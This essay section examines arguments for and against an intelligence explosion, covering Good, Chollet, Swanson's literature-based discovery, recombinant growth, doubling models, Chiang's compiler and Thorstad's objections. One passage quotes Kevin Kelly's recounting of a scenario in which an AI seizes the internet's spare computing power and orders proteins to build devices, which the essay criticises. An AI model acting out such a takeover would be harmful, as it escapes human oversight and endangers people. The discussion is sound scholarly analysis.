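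Good's argument has a gap at this point, and Chalmers inherits it. Both define the crucial machine as more intelligent than any one person, but no one person will build it. If a thousand researchers build it, a machine slightly better than each of them is not necessarily a better designer than all of them together. If their work simply added up, one such machine would increase the group's output by about 0.1 per cent. The usual repair is to run many copies of the machine. On the same assumption, a thousand copies would at least double the output, but then the improving system is a laboratory of people and machines, and how fast it improves depends on how well they work together.

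Campbell does better here than Good. A society of science-machines builds F-1 and puts all its members' knowledge into F-1's memory. This gives the reader a reason to believe one machine could take over from the group that made it. The reason isn't quite sufficient, because F-1 still needs Roal, who was never part of the memory.

### Chollet's case and the replies

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, goes further and argues that the whole idea of a mind improving itself is mistaken. He published his essay on 27 November 2017 and lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, though the critics who answered it at the time give the title as "The Impossibility". He argues that intelligence belongs to a system that includes a body, surroundings and a culture, and he objects to treating it as a property of an isolated brain that could be increased without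 changing anything else. He says one can't speed up a whole factory just by making the conveyor belt run faster.

His example for the body is a newborn human brain placed in an octopus. The brain might not survive a few days, because it is suited to a body with hands that can grab and eyes on a moving head. For surroundings and culture, he points to children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak. He also says that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its great problems. He argues that no individual could build an AI, since that takes a civilisation, and concludes that a future AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself.

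Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and says that using it to find limits on AI "is not a promising sign". Yudkowsky explains why in MIRI's reply. Most possible sequences of heads and tails have no pattern, so nothing can predict them, but the real world is full of patterns. Consider three ways of predicting a coin:

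- A fixed rule gives heads a 73 per cent chance every time. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this comes to about two-thirds. The rule can learn any bias, but if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, it only ever learns that heads come up a third of the time.
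- A person soon notices the repetition and predicts almost every toss.

In a world with patterns, a person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed rule, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine more general than a person. This seems right, but it only ranks minds, and the proportionality thesis also requires a measure of how far apart they are.

On the body, Yudkowsky answers that people already drive cars and fly aeroplanes, though nothing in their ancestry prepared them for it, and that needing a few days to practise with a new body would hardly matter. On the children, he argues that human infants have always grown up among other people, so evolution didn't select for brains that could develop alone, but that this doesn't mean nobody could design one. In both cases, he says, Chollet shows that a mind needs some experience and then writes as if it needed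 a great deal.

Yudkowsky's answer about clever people is that humans differ little from one another. If a new mental ability depended on ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complicated machinery in the brain must therefore be nearly the same in everybody. Einstein had a slightly better version of the standard brain, so his limits tell us little about a brain a hundred times larger or one with a different design. Yudkowsky tests any argument of this kind by asking whether it would also have proved that humans can't do much more than chimpanzees.

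He answers the claim that it takes a civilisation with two examples from games. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game of chess against thousands of people who agreed on their moves over the internet, and he won, so large numbers of human brains don't combine very efficiently. Human civilisation took centuries to accumulate its knowledge of Go, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days by playing against itself.

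The comparison with Go is the weakest part of the reply. Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one. Nobody has rules like that for designing minds or for chemistry. Yudkowsky anticipates such a distinction and sees no reason to accept it, but the lack of a quick and certain test seems like one. So he shows that Chollet hasn't proved an intelligence explosion impossible, but he doesn't refute Chollet's point that a mind depends on what its surroundings can teach it, and how fast.

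Another critic, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, partly agrees with Chollet. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), he accepts that intelligence alone rarely makes anyone influential, but thinks science has been speeding up because it keeps producing better tools for doing science. He expects this to continue, and sees little use in thinking of computers as a new species. Chollet accepts that such loops exist. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says it typically doesn't explode because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck.

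Campbell's machine, F-1, has tentacles, a laboratory and many other machines around it, so it is not a brain in a jar. The narrator describes its kind as utterly dependent on cooperation. It also has a culture of a sort, seven centuries of research. But F-1 wakes up with every fact in science and gets its question from Roal. Chollet could still object that a store of facts is a poor substitute for growing up among other people, who also teach a child which questions are worth asking.

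## Can a machine make great discoveries by combining what is already known?

The narrator of "The Last Evolution" boasts that "from any three facts" the machines of 2538 could have worked out the whole universe. Campbell was praising their logic, and readers need not take the claim literally. People have tested his more modest idea that discoveries come from recombining known facts. The first tests did not use a machine that could think.

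### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist at the University of Chicago, was not a doctor, but in 1986 he identified a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease by combining two groups of medical articles. One group reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other changes. The other reported that blood can be abnormally viscous in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers close up. Together, the articles suggested that fish oil might help these patients, a conclusion nobody had published. Swanson compared 25 articles from the first group with 34 from the second and found no citations linking them.

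Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the general pattern, in which one set of articles shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, so A may affect C. If the two sets never cite each other, and no third article cites them together, quite possibly nobody has noticed the connection. Swanson and Smalheiser blame specialisation, because science splits as it grows into more fields, each small enough for one person to follow. The number of possible connections between fields then grows much faster than the number of articles.

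The method only finds connections that may be worth investigating. The chain from A to C doesn't prove anything, as Swanson and Smalheiser say themselves. For example, exercise raises blood pressure while it lasts, and high blood pressure damages arteries, but people who exercise tend to have healthier arteries.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, at Albany Medical College, soon investigated this one. They gave 32 Raynaud patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long cold took to stop blood flow in a finger. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form, which occurs by itself, the doctors could no longer trigger an attack in five of eleven on fish oil, compared with one of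 nine on olive oil. They found no benefit in the secondary form, which accompanies another illness.

In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) welcomed the trial as support for his method. The trial was small enough that different results in two or three patients would have changed the comparison a good deal. The doctors' abstract gives a physiological reason for trying fish oil and doesn't mention Swanson, so they may have had the idea independently. Swanson had published it first, though, after reaching it by reading.

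By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven such cases. In one, eleven indirect connections suggested that a lack of magnesium plays a part in migraine, and more than twelve research groups later reported evidence for this. In another, some evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin protects against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found reasons in other articles to think it might worsen the mental problems of people who already had the disease.

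Swanson calls the scientific literature "a potential source of countless recombinant ideas" (quoted in Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*). His results support this, but only on a small scale. A treatment that delays attacks in cold fingers is useful, but it is a much smaller discovery than the new source of energy that F-1 finds. Progress after Swanson was also slower than "countless" suggests. Other researchers built programs that proposed new ideas, such as thalidomide for chronic hepatitis C, but Bekhuis notes that they nearly always tested these programs by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's earliest results.

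### How many combinations are there?

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on recombination. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones. The station can then cross the new varieties too, and knowledge builds on itself in the same way.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of ideas. A collection of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 1,000 ideas give 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. A laboratory that tested one combination a day would need almost 1,370 years for the pairs alone. A thousand such laboratories could finish the pairs in about sixteen months but would need 455 years for the triples. With 2,000 ideas, there are about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples, so learning more makes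 the backlog longer.

Weitzman concludes that our ability to process ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth more than our ability to generate them. Campbell's F-1 would have had the same problem without Roal's guess to narrow the search. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) repeats a story in which the economist George Akerlof, at an early seminar on this kind of calculation, agreed that the number of combinations was huge but asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream".

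Jones calculates how much people gain by testing more combinations. He treats each combination as a recipe whose value is a random draw, and assumes that people use only the best recipe they have found. If they have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one beats all of them is about 1 in K, so improvements become rarer as they test more. Similarly, if the climate is stable and records go back 1,000 days, today has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the hottest day on record.

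How much the best recipe improves depends on how rare very good recipes are. Let P(x) be the probability that a recipe is better than x.

- If P(x) = e<sup>−θx</sup>, very good recipes are extremely rare, and the value of the best one grows in proportion to log K. Going from a thousand trials to a million only doubles it.
- If P(x) = x<sup>−β</sup>, very good recipes are less rare, and the value of the best one grows in proportion to K<sup>1/β</sup>. With β = 2, going from a thousand trials to a million makes it about 32 times as high.

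So a machine that can test a thousand times as many ideas might do twice as well or 32 times as well, depending on how the value of ideas is distributed, which nobody knows in general. Jones leans towards the first kind of distribution. If most new ideas are small, people need more of them each year to keep growth steady, and the yearly numbers of patents and academic papers have risen.

Even with the first distribution, growth can be steady if the number of recipes grows exponentially. If each of N ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2<sup>N</sup> recipes. The logarithm of 2<sup>N</sup> is proportional to N, so the best recipe improves in step with the number of ingredients. But each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes to evaluate. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and sixty make more than a billion billion. Jones supposes that researchers can keep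 up. Nobody could cook a billion billion dishes, so researchers would need a way to judge vast numbers of recipes at once, such as a theory that rules most of them out.

Recombination is common. Jones cites a study of American patents in which the share based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three-quarters in recent decades. This is weaker support for Campbell than it looks, because nearly every invention combines things that existed before. Nearly every new sentence likewise combines old words, and Swift's Engine could keep producing new combinations of words.

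### Recognising a good combination

Swanson's own discovery shows how hard it is for a simple program to pick out good combinations. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranks everything in the medical literature that might be connected with a given disease. When the program ranked candidates for Raynaud's disease by how many intermediate links they shared with the disease, fish oil came 1,025th. With a more elaborate statistical measure, it fell to 1,512th. Magnesium ranked higher for migraine, at 166th and 458th on the same two measures.

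Some of the candidates above fish oil were connections that doctors already knew about, and some of the others may have been good ideas that nobody had tested. Swanson hadn't worked down a list like this, and a researcher who started at the top and ran a trial of each new candidate would probably have given up long before reaching fish oil.

Swanson and Smalheiser's own program, ARROWSMITH, searched for words that appeared in article titles on two subjects chosen by the user, such as magnesium and migraine. It left out about 5,000 words that were too common or vague to be helpful. An expert then had to decide which of the shared words pointed to a real connection. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that this took a high level of expertise, and that the difficulty of handling meaning in ordinary language made it hard to automate more of the work.

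In July 1939 Campbell, then editor of *Astounding*, published *Tools for Brains* (Vernon, 1939), an article about the same weakness in calculating machines. Leo Vernon greatly admired what the machines could do but concluded that they could not think. A calculation of the moon's motion had taken thirty years with machines worked by hand from a keyboard. At Columbia University, six machines the size of pianos did it in two years, punching some 250,000 cards.

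Vernon looked forward to a machine that would fill a building, where a physicist's numbers would be "combined and recombined" by the million. Campbell had used almost the same phrase for the facts in F-1's memory. Vernon also thought the new machines might lead to new designs for computing machines. But he expected people to do the thinking. A machine couldn't say "That's plain cockeyed", as the article's introductory line puts it, so if somebody gave it the wrong constants for an atom, it would go on printing results for an atom that couldn't exist.

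### Why reading everything may not be enough

In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that even a machine with excellent judgement about which ideas to pursue would have to wait for experiments. He quotes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and needs a few hours more to work out how artificial proteins fold. It then orders proteins by email, and two days later it has the parts for a tiny device that can build more advanced devices. Kelly says such stories rest on "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

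One of his objections is that the existing scientific literature doesn't contain the necessary facts. Nobody can learn how the human body works just by reading all of it and thinking, because much of what they would need to know has never been measured. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would discover nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

The other difficulty is time, because thinking faster does not make a cell age faster. Simulations can run faster than life, but someone has to check them against real cells, which develop at their normal speed. Kelly expects longer lives to require many generations of experiments on living things, and no machine could do these quickly.

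In the fish-oil case, Swanson could infer a possible benefit from what others had written, but testing it required a trial that followed patients for 17 weeks. The trial found that fish oil helped only one form of the condition, which was new information.

But Kelly underestimates how much people can learn from data they already have. Protein folding, one of the problems in the scenario he mocks, is a good example. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described a system that predicts the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. The system learned from structures that laboratories had already published. Kelly could fairly reply that computation succeeded only after experimenters had spent decades collecting those structures.

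Kelly doesn't deny that a very intelligent machine would speed science up, and he thinks it would ask questions that no human would. He disputes the claim that it could transform the world in days. His argument is much weaker against the claim that it could do so over ten years, since it could choose its experiments well and run many at once. The argument also hardly applies to mathematics, where most work needs computing power but no laboratory.

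### How much can a closed program add to what it knows?

A mathematical result seems to set a stricter limit than Kelly's. It concerns a program that gets nothing from outside once it starts, such as new books, experimental results or advice. The algorithmic information in a file is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros contain very little, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost always contain about a million bits, because the shortest way to record them is usually to list them all.

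Suppose a program P<sub>1</sub> writes an improved program P<sub>2</sub>, which writes P<sub>3</sub>, and so on. Anyone can describe the nth program in this chain as follows.

1. Write down P<sub>1</sub>.
2. Write down the number n.
3. Add a short, fixed instruction to run the chain until the nth program appears.

Together, these three items are a program that outputs P<sub>n</sub>, so the shortest program that does this can't be longer than they are. If K(P) stands for the algorithmic information in P, then

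K(P<sub>n</sub>) ≤ K(P<sub>1</sub>) + log<sub>2</sub> n + smaller terms.

Writing a number as large as a million takes about 20 bits, and a billion takes about 30. So after a billion rounds of improvement, the program can contain only some 30 bits more than the original, plus the smaller terms. Yampolskiy reports a proof of this kind by Matt Mahoney, and takes it to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

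That conclusion doesn't follow if "knowledge" has its ordinary meaning, because algorithmic information doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. The first billion digits of pi contain very little of it, since a short program can produce them all, but nobody knew the billionth digit until a computer calculated it. Similarly, the usual axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and a short program can list everything that follows from them. Most of the list is trivial, like 2 + 2 = 4, but it also contains theorems that took mathematicians centuries to prove. None of them adds more information to the axioms than its position in the list.

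A theorem is surprising because people couldn't work it out in the time they had. A closed program can therefore produce any number of surprises. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started with little more than the rules of Go.

Yampolskiy makes a related argument that a program that could write a more intelligent program must already be just as intelligent, since it could solve the same problems by writing the new program and running it. This is true if the old program has unlimited time. But a chess player who takes a thousand years over each move is not as good as one who takes a minute, even if both choose the same moves.

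The result does rule out deriving facts that don't follow from the starting point. If a program has no information about whether a compound is poisonous, and can't derive the answer from what it does know, more thinking won't help. Random guesses would add algorithmic information, but they wouldn't make the program better informed about the compound. Likewise, a machine can deduce the whole universe from three facts only if the universe follows from them. F-1 starts with far more than three facts. It can also talk to Roal and act on the world, so it isn't closed, and the limit doesn't apply to it directly.

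### Does knowledge matter more than design?

Combining facts requires both a stock of facts and a way to combine them, and people have long disagreed about which is harder to get. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) recounts how the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in his book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), imagined a giant gramophone with a hundred trillion recorded answers to all possible questions. The gramophone has a stock of answers but understands nothing. It copes badly with a question that refers to an earlier one, and it can't pool its answers to similar questions. Its designer keeps improving it, adding the ability to link facts and draw conclusions, until it becomes an intelligent machine. Lem thought there would be no sharp line between the gramophone and the intelligent machine.

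The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat believed that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge to start with. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc, in which his staff wrote out common sense in formal logic, one statement at a time. They included facts so obvious that no encyclopaedia mentions them, such as that people stop buying things after they die. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge to understand ordinary text, it could learn by reading on its own.

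Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Cyc when they debated the intelligence explosion on their shared blog in 2008. Hanson defended Lenat in a post called *I Heart CYC*. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from a great deal of accumulated content, and that clever overall designs matter less than AI researchers like to believe. If so, a small team with a brilliant design couldn't suddenly overtake everyone else, because accumulating content takes many people a long time, and they can trade it with each other.

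Yudkowsky thought the design mattered more. He saw Cyc's statements as mostly labels that meant something to the people who typed them in but not to the machine. He thought a mind with the right machinery for learning would collect its own knowledge. He pointed out that chimpanzees and humans have brains of much the same design, and argued that the fairly small differences had led to enormous differences in what they could do. Hanson replied that humans pulled ahead because they became able to share what they learned and pass it on, which he thought also supported the importance of content.

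Language models have since given some support to each side. Their breadth comes from content, since developers get far more knowledgeable systems by training similar designs on more text. But a fairly simple learning method extracted that knowledge from ordinary writing, without anyone typing it in as logical statements. Cyc never did this on a comparable scale. It seems Hanson was right about how much a mind needs to know, and Yudkowsky was right that hand-written statements were a poor way to supply it.

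In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that this could affect the speed of an intelligence explosion. Centuries of human knowledge are already written down, so a machine that learned to read with understanding could absorb it quickly and become much more capable, even if its design was hard to improve. The jump would be largest if the machine became intelligent before it did its reading.

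Developers of language models reversed this order, training the models on the text first and developing their skill at long chains of reasoning later. So today's systems have probably already had most of the gain Bostrom described. The remaining knowledge is in unpublished records, skilled people's unwritten know-how, and experiments nobody has done.

### Have language models made discoveries this way?

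A language model that has absorbed much of the world's public text seems ideally placed to do what Swanson did. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had more or less memorised human knowledge hadn't connected any of it to make a discovery. It was a good question at the time, because if having all that knowledge were enough, F-1's modern counterparts should have been making discoveries from the day their training ended.

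One likely reason is that training on text rewards a model for predicting what people have written, and nobody has written about a connection that nobody has noticed. The model may contain both halves of the idea but never combine them unless something prompts it to. Since 2023, developers have increasingly trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and have let them reason at length before answering. These changes improve the search for good combinations rather than the stock of facts.

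Testing whether a model can repeat even Swanson's first discovery is hard. The training data of any recent model includes text about fish oil and Raynaud's disease, so a correct answer might come from memory. In 2006, Bekhuis suggested a better test, in which researchers give a program only the literature up to a certain date and see whether it predicts later findings. For a language model, this would mean training on nothing written after, say, 1985, which would be much harder than searching old article titles.

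### Mathematics

Mathematics should be the easiest case for a machine that only thinks, since a proof needs no laboratory, but early successes there still needed careful interpretation. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that he had listed them as open because he didn't know of any solutions, and that the model had found existing papers in which other people had solved them. This was useful to mathematicians, and it fits Swanson's description of undiscovered public knowledge almost exactly.

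The claims a year later were much larger. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

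A Lean proof is strong evidence, because the checking program accepts no gaps. People still have to check that the formal statement matches its English version and decide whether the theorem is interesting. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof may contain errors. It published the collection on 6 October 2026, so independent mathematicians have barely begun to examine it.

If most of the results stand, they will be good evidence that a machine can go well beyond what its training text states outright. They fit the mathematics of closed programs, in which enough computation can produce new theorems from old axioms. Their support for Campbell's theory of imagination is less clear. A proof nearly always combines known methods, but finding one may depend more on a long, well-directed search than on how many methods the machine has learned.

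### Laboratory science

In biology, a model can propose an idea in minutes, but finding out whether it is true takes much longer. In early 2025, an idea from Google's "AI co-scientist", a system of language models that generates and criticises hypotheses, could unusually be checked without that wait. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but hadn't yet published the answer. They gave the system the question, and within about two days it ranked their answer first among its suggestions. The answer was that these pieces of DNA travel in particles that take their tails from viruses, and using tails from several kinds of virus allows the DNA to reach several species.

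The system can't have copied the conclusion from a paper that didn't yet exist. But the team's 2023 paper had already reported that the particles take their tails from viruses, so the system had most of the information it needed and a well-chosen question. It combined these into a plausible hypothesis, as in Swanson's work. The hypothesis was confirmed immediately only because the laboratory had already done the experiments.

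Anthropic made a stronger claim in September 2026, when it said that its model Claude had helped discover a previously unknown system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then asked how much of the credit belonged to Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

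The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic said "helped". But if the Copenhagen group is right, the case is poor evidence that a model can find such a system from published text alone, because the researchers gave Claude information it couldn't have found by reading. To measure what Claude added to their findings, one would need to know exactly what the researchers had already concluded and what they had told it.

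## Would each improvement make the next one faster, or would progress fade?

A chain of machines that design better machines could speed up, keep a steady pace or slow almost to a stop. For an intelligence explosion, the time each machine takes to design the next must get shorter, or at least stay short for many steps. In Campbell's story, the steps don't get steadily shorter. A better machine does research faster, but it may face harder problems because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements.

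### Successive doublings

Suppose each generation of machines does research twice as fast as the one before, and each doubling of speed takes k times as much work as the previous doubling. Each new generation then has k times as much work to do and does it at twice the speed, so each step takes k/2 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first step takes 12 months.

| k | Length of each step, in months | Time for ten doublings |
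|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 … | 45 months |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 … | 113 years |

In the first row, each step is 50% harder than the last, but progress still accelerates because the machines' speed grows faster than the difficulty. The total time never exceeds 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, however many steps there are, so the model, taken literally, predicts infinitely many doublings within four years.

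No real process can reach infinity in a finite time. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth in the same way and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect about 11 billion people in 2100. A prediction of infinity by a certain date shows only that the model must break down before then.

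Economists usually state the condition for acceleration in terms of the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software is more efficient if it achieves the same results with less computing power. Suppose r is 1 and researchers have done 100 units of work so far. The next doubling of efficiency brings the total to 200, so it costs 100 units. The one after that brings the total to 400 and costs 200. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last, so k is 2. The same reasoning for other values of r gives

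k = 2<sup>1/r</sup>.

If doubling efficiency also doubles research speed, each step takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 times as long as the last, so the steps get shorter only if r is above 1. In the table, k = 1.5 corresponds to an r of about 1.7, and k = 3 to an r of about 0.63.

Little changes at first when r crosses 1. Ten doublings take about fourteen and a half years with r at 0.9 and a little under eight with r at 1.1. The gap becomes enormous only if the process continues for a long time.

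### Bostrom's two quantities

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the same contest with a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Suppose a system does its own design work, with optimisation power proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, at a steady rate. Going from 1 to 2 takes one unit of improvement and going from 2 to 4 takes two, so each doubling needs twice the work of the one before, as in the second row of the table. For each doubling to be faster than the last, recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom's example sets it at 1/I, so every doubling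 takes the same amount of work and k is 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, and so on, for a total of 24 months. With Bostrom's own numbers, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at eighteen.

Whether ideas seem to be getting harder or easier to find can depend on whether we count doublings or units of improvement. When k is 1.5, each doubling takes more work than the last, but each unit takes less, because a doubling contains twice as many units as the one before.

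Bostrom supports the idea that recalcitrance could fall in this way by asking readers to suppose that computers' capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. He gets the figure by combining Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, with advances in software. Thorstad objects that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transistors, and that effort was far from constant, because the chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the pace.

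### What the simple model leaves out

The model sets no limit on how fast machines can become. If physics or mathematics allowed only five more doublings, progress in the first row of the table would still be dramatic, but it would stop after about three years, with machines 32 times as fast.

It also sets no minimum length for a step. If training a new AI system takes at least three months, however good its designers are, the steps in the first row would shrink to 3.8 months by the fifth generation and then stay at three months. Research speed would still grow sixteenfold a year, but that growth rate would no longer rise.

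The model holds both k and the stock of computers fixed, but both are likely to change. Better AI can earn money to buy more chips, which would speed up progress even if software research alone did not. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, treat improving software as the classic feedback loop and add loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. Those loops should be slower because people or machines have to build factories.

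### Chiang's compiler

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that the process would get as far as a second step. His essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) begins with St Anselm, who argued in the eleventh century that God must exist because a God that didn't exist would not be the greatest being imaginable. Chiang thinks that Good's argument similarly defines a being into existence. He points out that we have no evidence that a person with an IQ of 100 knows how to raise it to 120, or that people above some level of intelligence would know how to make such gains.

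He does find one kind of program that improves itself, the compiler. It translates programmers' code into instructions that a computer can carry out, and a good one produces instructions that run quickly.

1. Programmers write the code for a good compiler and translate it with a crude one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because a crude compiler made it.
2. They give the new compiler its own code to translate. It produces a fast version of itself.
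3. They do this again, and get the same program as before.

The compiler improves once and then stops, because it has become faster at using its method but hasn't found a better one. A person has to invent a new method before it can improve further. In the model, the first doubling takes almost no time and the second would take forever.

Chiang's compiler example shows that applying a program to itself is not enough, but it doesn't refute Good's argument, which is about a machine that can invent. A system that could write the code for a better compiler would be doing the programmers' part of the work, which Chiang's compiler never does.

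Chiang also considers an AI as capable as one person, working for a hundred years. At a thousand lines of code a day, it could almost write the 45 million lines of Windows XP, which he considers a far smaller task than writing an AI more intelligent than itself. But a thousand copies could write that much in about six weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026. AI can now write code quickly, so the difficulty is knowing what code to write.

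His stronger point, which resembles Chollet's, is that people do improve their own powers, but as a civilisation rather than as individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, agrees. This point counts against the idea of a lone program that rewrites itself, but much less against a loop of improvement that involves a whole laboratory.

### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest take longer and longer to catch. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks machines that do research will also see their returns fall, because even a better researcher can't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

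He is surely right that there is a decline, but in the model its speed matters too, and his example of computer chips is surprisingly favourable to an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or once every two years. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5 and a k of about 1.15. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research speed, progress would have accelerated sharply.

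Thorstad challenges the second of those conditions. The number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

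This is a serious objection, but its strength varies with the scale used to measure progress. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The argument depends on how much faster a machine does research, which neither scale measures.

Thorstad also objects that hardware can't keep improving as it did, because the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Better software might get round this for a while, but it must have limits too. Another of his objections is that extraordinary evidence is required for the extraordinary claim that growth will be sustained until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The evidence clearly falls short of that, though a smaller claim, such as three years' progress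 in one year, needs much less.

### Waiting for computers and experiments

Thorstad's remaining objection is about bottlenecks. If machines could do nine-tenths of a job instantly and the last tenth still took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Kevin Kelly made a similar point about having to wait for living cells. AI research has a bottleneck too, because most ideas about training have to be tried on a computer.

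Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. If a company gained a million excellent AI researchers but no more computers, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

They could also use the computers more efficiently. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that researchers could probably get round two obstacles, slow training and experiments that need a lot of computing power. This is partly because better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient. A laboratory that halves the computing power an experiment needs can run twice as many on the same machines.

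A discovery does less to speed up the next one if it helps only in very large training runs. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, small experiments may miss the best ideas, and a company may not be able to use those ideas until it buys more chips.

Researchers don't yet know how well thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from how AI companies reacted to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computers, but their findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different numbers of researchers and computers, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers,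 or both.

Progress may also come in spurts if AI helps with only part of the work. If a program has two parts that take an hour each, an AI that made the second part instantaneous would double the program's speed, but further work on that part could not make the program any faster. Similarly, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

### EURISKO

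Programs that try to improve themselves have existed for more than forty years. Before he started Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what was worth investigating. AM rediscovered prime numbers and other familiar ideas, then stopped finding much that was new. Lenat concluded that it was exploring new areas of mathematics with heuristics suited to the old ones.

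His next program, EURISKO, could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. This is close to what Good had called learning of type II, where a system improves its own method of improving.

EURISKO had its best-known success in a game where players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat entered the program's designs in an American championship in 1981 and won with an odd fleet of mostly small, slow, heavily armed ships. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again the next year. He had checked the program's results each morning and steered it away from dead ends, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

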